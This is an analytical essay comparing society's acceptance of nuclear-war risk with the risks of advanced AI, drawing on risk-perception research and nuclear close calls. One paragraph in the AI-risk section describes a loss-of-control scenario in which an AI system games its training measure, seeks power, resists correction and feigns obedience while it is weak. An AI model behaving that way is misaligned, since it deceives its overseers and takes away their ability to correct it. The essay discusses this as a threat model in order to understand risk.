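# Does society's acceptance of nuclear risk set a precedent for advanced AI?

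## Nuclear risk, advanced AI and what it means to accept a risk

People have lived with the possibility of nuclear war since 1945, and most have carried on with their lives. Advanced AI may pose a danger on a similar scale. Those who write about AI disagree over whether the nuclear experience shows how much catastrophic risk a society is willing to run, which would give AI companies and governments a benchmark. Much of the disagreement is about the facts of weapons and machines, and a good deal of it is about what it means to "accept" a risk.

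### Nuclear arsenals since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Those two bombs had yields of 16 and 21 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT). American warheads today range from 8 kilotons to 475 or more, according to security analyst Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, and a single long-range missile can carry several. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) estimates that one warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

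The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is kept up to date, estimates that nine countries held roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, and some 2,100 are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. Most of the fall since 1986 came in the 1990s. The total still drops a little each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

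*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable nuclear warheads rose by roughly 130 during 2025, though part of that rise comes from a new estimate of Russian forces rather than from new weapons. It was the ninth yearly increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

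The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped the strategic (roughly, long-range) nuclear forces of the two countries, which have the biggest arsenals. It expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that no agreement caps either arsenal for the first time in more than half a century.

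Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked out a successor. Donald Trump turned the offer down, and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, gives this account in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

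The presidents of all three countries met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026 no negotiations are under way, and China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is by far the smallest. Kimball called the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient" and pointed out that the same three states, along with Britain and France, had committed to more in 2022.

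### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule, known as sole authority, to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Dumbacher writes that President Truman wanted to keep the decision away from his generals. The president need not consult anyone. Military advisers may offer advice, but under the rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they must then transmit the order and carry it out. There would be little time for advice during a Russian missile attack, because a missile needs about thirty minutes to reach the continental United States and officers would spend part of that time detecting the attack and checking that it was real.

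Other states handle launch authority differently. The table below combines warhead estimates from Kristensen and colleagues with descriptions of launch authority from *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which draws on laws, doctrines and officials' statements.

| Country | Warheads, early 2026 | Who has authority to order use | Do voters elect that person to the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
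| Russia | 5,420 | President | Yes |
| United States | 5,042 | President | Yes, indirectly |
| China | 620 | Central Military Commission, under the president | No |
| France | 370 | President | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Prime minister | No, by appointment |
| India | 190 | Political council under the prime minister | No, by appointment |
| Pakistan | 170 | Committee of the National Command Authority | No, by appointment |
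| Israel | 90 | Prime minister | No, by appointment |
| North Korea | 60 | Supreme leader | No |

Several of these entries are uncertain. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* (2017), Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff would probably also have to approve a launch, and several experts say no single person in Israel can order one. The authority to order a launch is also different from the ability to carry one out. Officers further down the chain of command hold the keys and codes, and nearly every nuclear state claims to require two people to act together at certain points.

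These arrangements exist because of what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. A leader wants the weapons always to fire on a proper order and never without one, but measures that help with the first tend to hurt the second. Lewis and Tertrais doubt that any arrangement can satisfy every demand people make of it. None of the nine arrangements gives the public a part in the decision itself.

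### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

Governments justify these arsenals mainly by deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worthwhile. The threat works only if the other side believes the means to carry it out would survive an attack. Nuclear states therefore put great effort into protecting some of their weapons, for instance by putting them on submarines.

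When each of two rivals can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, they are in the condition that strategists call mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither can win by shooting first, so neither has much reason to. The same weapons supply both the protection and the danger, since a threat that nobody could carry out would deter nobody. (Some strategists have proposed an AI counterpart, in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects.)

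Mutually assured destruction gives a rational leader with good information a strong reason not to launch a nuclear attack. It offers much less protection against false alarms or a conventional war that escalates, and Dumbacher reports that most analysts now consider miscalculation and escalation greater risks than a planned surprise attack.

### Advanced AI and its routes to catastrophe

Discussions of both technologies often refer to catastrophic and existential risks. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity or wrecks civilisation. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Every existential risk is also catastrophic, but a war that killed a third of the world's people and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic without being existential. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could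 overthrow would be existential even if most people survived its founding.

"Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. It includes artificial general intelligence, at about the human level, and superintelligence, above it. The best systems at the end of 2026 reach that standard in some fields, including mathematics and programming, and still fall short in others, though that may not last. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recounts that in July leading technologists warned they could be close to automating AI research. They said that AI that improves AI could speed up development, perhaps "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

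*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is still a convenient guide to the ways such systems might cause a catastrophe. Three of these matter most for a comparison with nuclear weapons.

One risk is misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. An AI assistant that could coach less skilled people through the work would make that number far larger, and a single release of a contagious agent might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI drug-design system built to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. These were only computer designs, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals,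 but the search had needed no human guidance.

War is another route. Armed forces that let machines decide can act faster than those that wait for people, so each side, even a reluctant one, feels pressure to hand over more decisions. An accident between two automated forces could then grow into a war before any human stepped in. This route can involve nuclear weapons directly. Kimball worries that commanders in a crisis will have less time to think, will choose from options that an algorithm has drawn up, and will trust the machine over their own judgement. Kristensen and Korda assume that, for now, AI in nuclear command systems mostly does support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, though the nuclear states have yet to settle how to put that principle into practice or enforce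 it.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them, is the route with no close nuclear parallel. Developers train a system to score well on something they can measure, which is never quite what they want. A capable system may pursue the measure at the expense of what they want, and its goals may also drift as circumstances change. More resources and freedom of action will usually help it achieve whatever goals it ends up with, so it has a reason to seek power and resist correction. It may also have a reason to look obedient while it is still weak. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as a more technical problem than the other routes, and the argument for this risk relies more on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist.

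They also list organisational accidents as a source of risk. A company might accidentally leak a dangerous model or have one stolen, which could lead to misuse or loss of control.

### Three things "society accepts the risk" can mean

Suppose somebody says that society accepts the risk of nuclear war. The sentence could be true in one sense and false in two others.

Society's acceptance of nuclear risk might mean that people approved the risk. In the strict sense, people accept a risk when they know about the danger, judge the risk worth taking and are free to refuse it. For example, a patient with a bad hip learns from the surgeon how often the operation kills, weighs that against years of pain, and chooses to go ahead when they could have refused.

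Accepting a risk might mean only putting up with it. A family rents a flat beside a busy road and breathes the exhaust for years because they can't afford a quieter street. They tolerate the fumes without approving of them.

Acceptance might also mean that somebody imposed the risk. Suppose a trader fills the cellar of an apartment block with fireworks to sell at New Year and doesn't tell the neighbours. He made the choice and will keep the profit, while everyone upstairs shares the danger. If the neighbours find out and cannot get him to stop, they may come to tolerate the fireworks, but they still did not make the decision.

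People carry on with their daily lives in all three cases, so eighty years of ordinary life under nuclear weapons does not show that they approve of the risk. Voters in some nuclear states have had a limited say, because they could have elected parties that promised to disarm. Yet 61% of Americans told pollsters that they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. People in most of the world have no vote in any of the nine nuclear states, and a growing majority of governments reject nuclear weapons as a threat to everyone's security, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. For these people, "imposed" seems the closest description of the risk. The public also has incomplete information about nuclear arsenals. Washington and Moscow stopped publishing treaty data on their deployed forces in 2023, three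 years before New START lapsed. Britain has withheld its own figures since 2021 and France since 2026.

### The 2023 statement and the question it raised

Scholars were comparing AI with nuclear technology well before the public was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the comparison, some of them from the 2010s. It became common with a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The many signatories included the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice a worry that many found awkward to raise, according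 to their preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

The signatories asked for AI to get the same kind of priority as nuclear war, but they did not put a number on either risk or say how much of either anyone should accept. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the danger from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the one-sentence statement does not contain.

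One view is that society's acceptance of nuclear risk sets a precedent for advanced AI and gives a benchmark for judging its risk. On this view, governments and voters have for decades run a real chance of catastrophe for the sake of security, so running a comparable chance with AI, for comparable or larger benefits, would be nothing new. This argument holds only if they have accepted nuclear risk in the strict sense, or if there is a reason to treat putting up with a risk as close enough.

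Others see the same history as a warning. They argue that humanity built nuclear weapons before working out how to live with them, has survived so far partly by luck, and should not treat that survival as a reason to take a second such risk. Still others reject the comparison. Governments own nuclear weapons and hope never to use them, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies sell and people use every day, so whatever the public has or has not agreed to about nuclear weapons may be very weak evidence about AI.

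## The view that accepted nuclear risk is a yardstick for AI

Someone who wants to press ahead with advanced AI can build an argument out of the world's nuclear arsenals. Put as strongly as possible, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies knowingly keep nuclear weapons, although keeping them carries some chance of a catastrophic war.
2. They keep them because they judge that the benefits outweigh the risk.
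3. Advanced AI offers benefits at least as large, and probably larger.
4. A comparable risk from AI is therefore acceptable.

The view is attractive because an advocate can infer from past behaviour how big a chance of catastrophe is too big, instead of working it out from first principles. Risk analysts have been arguing about this kind of inference for more than fifty years.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

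In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer "How safe is safe enough?" by studying the risks people already ran. He used revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do instead of asking them. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, accident records would show which trade-offs people find acceptable. He also had to assume that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions.

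Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages. He then estimated the risk of death from activities such as flying and using electricity, put a value on their benefits, and plotted risk against benefit. He concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, at about 1,000 times the level of involuntary ones, such as food preservatives.

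The cube rule seems to support the yardstick argument, but its exponent depends on how the data are fitted. Under the rule, if AI is worth twice as much to the world as nuclear deterrence, people should put up with eight times the risk. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones.

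The involuntary curve had only four points. Otway and Cohen left out one of them, natural hazards, because it had no benefit attached and Starr had placed it arbitrarily. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but they showed that another reasonable method gave at most $100. Much of the miners' pay was for the work and not for the danger, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the cubic relationship became nearly linear. They thought Starr had hedged his results properly but that later writers had treated them as laws of human behaviour.

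Starr's finding that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from risks imposed on them is a bigger problem for the yardstick argument. Hardly anyone chose to live within range of a nuclear missile, and hardly anyone will have a say in whether a company trains a superintelligence. People do choose to use chatbots, but they don't choose to be exposed to a virus that a stranger designed with one. Both nuclear and AI risks are involuntary for nearly everyone who bears them, so if Starr was even roughly right, both fall under the stricter standard.

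Even if nuclear weapons and AI are held to the same strict standard, as an advocate might argue, today's nuclear risk can be a yardstick for AI only if it meets that standard. Starr's method can't establish that it does, because it relies on long accident records and a public that can adjust its behaviour. Someone who thinks flying is too dangerous can take the train, and the airlines will notice, but nobody can cut back on nuclear deterrence in that way. There is also no series of nuclear wars from which to estimate a death rate.

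The figure of 1,000 is itself uncertain. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a great deal, but they thought any exact ratio speculative because the two fitted curves cross. Studies of expressed preferences, which ask people directly and date back to a 1978 survey led by Baruch Fischhoff, show that acceptance depends on more than benefit and voluntariness. Slovic and colleagues report that people do tolerate more risk from activities they consider highly beneficial. But people also care about familiarity, control, fairness, how well the danger is understood, and whether it could kill many people at once. They also tend to regard the present risks of most activities as too high, which counts against treating the status quo as a balance that society has approved.

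### What nuclear weapons are supposed to have bought

The second premise depends on nuclear weapons having a benefit, usually said to be peace between the great powers. These powers fought two world wars in thirty years and have not fought another since 1945. The political scientists Richard Betts and Robert Jervis credit secure second-strike forces, which can retaliate after an attack, with preventing such wars and saving countless lives. Kenneth Waltz went further and argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war even less likely. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularised the name "the long peace" for this period, counted nuclear weapons as one cause among several.

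Some critics doubt that nuclear weapons kept the great powers from fighting. John Mueller, another political scientist, argued that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have prevented war anyway. Others warn that if deterrence fails, millions could die and civilisation might collapse.

It seems plausible that fear of nuclear war made leaders in Washington and Moscow more careful than they would otherwise have been. But there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare against, so nobody knows how many wars that fear prevented. The benefits of accepting nuclear risk are therefore nearly as uncertain as the risk itself, and a benchmark based on both will be imprecise.

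Researchers can more easily study whether the public sees it as a bargain at all. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, report a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. They ran it in June 2023, when Russian threats over Ukraine had put nuclear weapons in the news, and matched each national sample to the country's mix of ages and genders.

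Each person received a score from zero to three for support for deterrence and another for support for disarmament. The deterrence score was based on whether people would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on an ally, whether they would approve after a conventional attack, and whether they thought their own country should build nuclear weapons, or more of them. For disarmament, people got one point each for strongly rejecting the idea that nuclear use can be moral, wanting a smaller American arsenal, and supporting the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

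In every country, most people held views from both lists. A strong majority everywhere backed the ban treaty, including about 75% of people in countries under American nuclear protection, and about 45% of respondents strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons could ever be moral. But a majority everywhere also approved of American nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on an ally, and 53% of the whole sample approved of a nuclear response even to a conventional attack. Support for a bigger national arsenal ranged from 34% in the United States to 75% in India. Mixed views were just as common among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who often read about politics, so ignorance does not explain them.

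Sukin and colleagues suggest several ways to hold both views without contradiction. People may want disarmament for others and deterrence for themselves, or they may prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want protection until that is achievable. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Respondents were also never asked how large a chance of nuclear war they would accept for the sake of peace, and the yardstick argument depends on that number.

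Even so, the results help with the second premise. Many people do see some use in nuclear threats, so the public is not simply opposed and overruled. But a majority wants a worldwide ban, so at most it has judged the arrangement better than facing armed rivals without protection. That is much narrower than judging the arrangement good, and it depends on a situation that may have no match in AI.

### Who argues this way about AI

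Several prominent people have written about how much AI risk would be worth taking. Their writing can be used to support the third premise, but they do not base their figures on nuclear weapons.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, published *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

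Some readers took this for a forecast. Aaronson replied the following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was the risk he would tolerate. Asked for a forecast, he also gave about 2% as the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

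Aaronson mentions nuclear technology repeatedly in these posts, but never as a reason to accept risk from AI. Nuclear weapons are his classic example of an awe-inspiring technology that people restrict anyway. He points out that they could have dug canals or deflected asteroids, but governments decided in the 1960s not to make their use normal. He contrasts them with GPT, which as far as he knew had killed nobody. Nuclear power is his example of excessive caution, because he thinks protesters drove up its costs and left the world burning more fossil fuel. He also lists nuclear war among the dangers that had put his estimate of existential catastrophe this century well above 2% before AI became a concern. A few weeks later, he wrote that he did not dismiss the possibility that advanced AI would eventually need the same sorts of safeguards as nuclear weapons.

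In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. He argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might bring about that change.

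His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the same sum gives a limit of one in three.

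The 97% is a break-even point for average lifespan, not a recommendation. At a risk just below it, calculated life expectancy would rise slightly even though everyone would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom remarks that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and in his later models people are more averse to risk and can wait while safety research reduces the danger. In most versions the best delay is modest, often months or a few years, and he thinks a pause is most useful after the system exists and before its full release. The preface to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

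These results depend heavily on Bostrom's choice to count only the interests of people alive today, which means the loss of all future generations adds nothing to the harm of extinction. He says he has left their interests for another time, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence. In *full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

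The other choice is to compare superintelligence with surgery. A heart patient consents to the risk of an operation, but a single team launching superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, most of whom had not consented, so Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk applies fully. Those people also have different interests, so no one person could weigh the odds for everyone the way a patient weighs the odds of an operation. By Bostrom's own reckoning, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

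Bostrom never mentions nuclear weapons in the main text of his paper, but he does write that the world without superintelligence is already dangerous and that a well-behaved superintelligence could help governments avoid war. Aaronson likewise hopes that AI might help with humanity's other crises. Both treat existing dangers as something AI could reduce, whereas the yardstick view uses nuclear danger to judge how much more danger people will accept.

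The heads of the big AI companies have come closest to putting the two risks side by side. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) records that Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined Altman and Hassabis in signing the 2023 statement on extinction. All three went on building more powerful systems, so they may think the risk is worth running. But the statement they signed called for reducing the danger and did not specify an acceptable level.

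So the four-step argument is a reconstruction. Aaronson and Bostrom offer reasons to run a risk for the sake of AI's benefits, and the company heads mention nuclear war, but none of them uses society's acceptance of nuclear risk to argue for accepting risk from AI.

### The sheer size fallacy

Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has catalogued common mistakes in arguments about risk, including one he calls the sheer size fallacy. In his outline of it, which Curry reproduces in *Fallacies of risk*, X is accepted, Y is a smaller risk than X, so Y should be accepted. A typical example is the claim that people must put up with a chemical because it is less likely to kill them than lightning is.

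Hansson objects that nobody has to choose between the chemical and the lightning. Comparing two risks can settle a decision directly only when they are alternatives in that decision, such as two pesticides for the same crop. Strictly speaking, people accept a whole package that includes the risk, its benefits and anything else relevant to the choice, so the size of a risk alone doesn't justify accepting it.

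The yardstick argument is better than the bare fallacy because its third premise includes benefits, but it still leaves out the alternatives. A government that keeps nuclear weapons usually compares keeping them with facing an armed rival without them. With AI, the options might include building more slowly, building narrower systems that provide much of the medical benefit with little of the danger, or waiting for better safety methods. If those would capture most of the benefit, a large risk from the fastest route is hard to justify, however much nuclear risk people have accepted. An advocate can reply that the real alternative is a rival building advanced AI first. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition in AI and doesn't depend on the nuclear precedent.

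Bostrom avoids the fallacy because he compares launching now with launching later or never, which are options in the same decision. This is the right kind of comparison, even if a reader rejects his assumptions.

Building AI would not eliminate any nuclear weapons, so its risk would add to the existing one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nuclear war has an annual probability of 1% and that AI adds an independent catastrophic risk of the same size. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would rise from 1% to just under 2%. A society that could barely tolerate the nuclear risk has no reason to welcome another.

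Analysts often measure risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths, but two risks that are equal by this measure may not be equally acceptable. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, points out that one chance in ten of killing ten people then counts the same as one chance in a thousand of killing a thousand, although there are moral reasons to treat them differently. The calculation also leaves out who bears the danger and who profits. Hansson writes that it matters whether people endanger themselves or others to make their fortune. The owners of AI companies stand to gain in a way that the officers who guard nuclear missiles do not.

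Hansson also doubts that such risks can be measured well enough to compare. He describes a "tuxedo syndrome" in which analysts treat decisions about new technology like bets at roulette, where anyone can calculate the odds. A better comparison would be entering an unexplored jungle, where a traveller can only guess at the chance of meeting a tiger and has never heard of some of the other animals.

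### The case for consistency

Defenders of the yardstick view can reasonably reply that money, expertise and political attention are limited, and that a society that never compares its risks will use these resources badly. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi make this complaint in *Risk Within Reason*. They write that regulators may impose strict and expensive emission standards while ignoring the haphazard operation of nuclear weapons plants. As a result, the public pays more than it should for smaller health gains than it could have had.

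On this view, people who want AI companies to prove that their systems are almost perfectly safe, but never think about the roughly 2,100 warheads on high alert, should explain why they treat the two risks differently. Hansson's fallacy does not excuse them from doing so. The comparison prompts them to give a reason, and they may have a good one, for instance that it is far easier not to build a dangerous machine than to disarm nine states that already have one.

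Seemingly inconsistent reactions to risk can also be reasonable. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody outright, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, yet it shook the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people had reacted to the accident as a sign of trouble to come, which would explain a response that seems excessive when judged by deaths alone. A minor failure in a new and poorly understood AI system might deserve a strong response for the same reason.

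Zeckhauser and Viscusi want to equalise the return on effort across risks. If a million dollars would prevent more expected deaths when spent on AI safety than on securing warheads, AI safety should get the money, whichever risk is larger. This rule is useful for dividing a budget, but it doesn't establish how much remaining risk is acceptable once the money is spent. Consistency also doesn't require letting the risk from AI rise to the nuclear level, because a government could instead reduce the nuclear risk to whatever level it demands of AI.

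## The view that nuclear history is a warning

Others see the same eighty years of nuclear history as a warning. Besides pointing to luck, they argue that governments never asked the public whether to run the risk, and that the danger proved very hard to remove once it existed.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, had earlier worked on American nuclear war plans. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls a 1961 document in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the White House that their plan would kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. Including deaths in neighbouring and allied countries, Ellsberg put the total at about 600 million. He came to think that both superpowers had built a machine for ending most human life, and that a false alarm could set it off.

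In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman approached the danger as an engineer would, by dividing the path to nuclear war into steps: a triggering event, a major crisis, the first use of a weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. The early steps have occurred, so the absence of a nuclear war does not show that deterrence is safe. Hellman was struck that engineers had hardly studied how deterrence could fail, though they had studied failures of nuclear power stations in great detail.

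In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord extends the argument to all existential risks, including AI. People usually learn to handle a technology by trial and error, but that doesn't work when the first error can't be undone. Ord describes how physicists at Berkeley in 1942 worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. But bomb designers also wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert in a thermonuclear explosion, and a 1954 test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

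Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the makers of a superintelligence would get one attempt, because if it could defeat them, nobody would survive to learn from the failure. If they are right, AI could leave less room for error than nuclear weapons have, since people have survived nuclear near misses.

### Three close calls

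The argument from luck depends on a handful of incidents, and the popular versions of the best-known ones are partly wrong.

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy was hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear-armed torpedo. Hendrycks and colleagues open their survey of AI risks with the familiar story, in which depth charges explode around the overheated submarine, the captain and political officer agree to fire the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, who happens to be aboard, talks the captain out of it.

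The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed a different sequence of events. B-59 had come up at night to charge its batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff. American planes flew over at 20 to 30 metres, shone searchlights in their eyes and fired cannon near the boat. Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. Savitsky's order for the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

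Even this version is uncertain. The crew members who later described the order had not been on the tower. In his only known public account, given in 1997, Arkhipov avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and played down his own role. But if the Archive's reconstruction is right, a blocked stairway and one observant officer stopped the launch, and nobody had planned either as a safeguard.

The second incident began on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. About six minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and leaders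 decided not to retaliate.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. According to an official memo from June 1980, the cause was a stray test scenario, and staff were moving all testing to a separate computer.

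The most famous episode attributed to the November 1979 false alarm may have happened during another one, in June 1980. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president about a reported 2,200 incoming missiles when word came that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account used the November date. After the Archive released new documents, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) moved the episode to 3 June 1980. The Pentagon traced the June alarm to a 46-cent computer chip, though NORAD could not get the chip to fail again.

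On 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system falsely reported five American missiles, one after another. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) tells the popular version, in which Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. He judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and may have saved the world.

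Petrov did make that judgement, and it took courage, because the system's designers prided themselves on leaving the assessment to computers. But the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Petrov rang the next level up and insisted that it was a mistake. There were at least three more layers of command between him and a decision. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so the General Staff would at most have readied its forces to retaliate. War would probably not have followed if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, though nobody can be certain, and Petrov couldn't have known that at the time.

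### Luck or good safeguards?

The political scientist Scott Sagan set out the main academic dispute in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One school holds that careful organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents by using backups, training and strict procedures. Another, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that very complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan examined the American military's nuclear near misses and concluded that they fit Perrow's theory better.

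Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened at a fairly forgiving time. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, nervous officers might have launched bombers or worse. Sagan also thinks officials learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a man with the wrong tape instead of asking why one small fault could spread so far through the warning system. The 1979 alarm came from software meant to test that system.

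Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president to expect further false alerts but assured him that the people reading the data left "no chance" of an irreversible step. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, broadly agrees. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been prudent and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear use. The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

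The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas answers that people who study these incidents are prone to survivor's bias. Because disaster was avoided, they tend to assume that somebody was in control. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) found that individuals who set procedure aside had often prevented disaster. Pelopidas later led a European research project that, according to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, developed a way to identify luck in past incidents. The researchers looked for cases in which something outside anyone's control, such as a technical failure or a breach of protocol, averted a catastrophe. They concluded that deterrence alone does not explain why no unwanted explosion has happened.

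The incidents differ in whether the thing that stopped them could be relied on again. In 1979, independent sensors worked as intended and contradicted the screens. In 1983, the layers of command and the policy of waiting for explosions would probably have worked even without Petrov. These two cases support Brown and Tertrais more than popular accounts suggest. B-59 supports Pelopidas, because it was stopped by a blocked stairway, which a navy can't expect to happen again.

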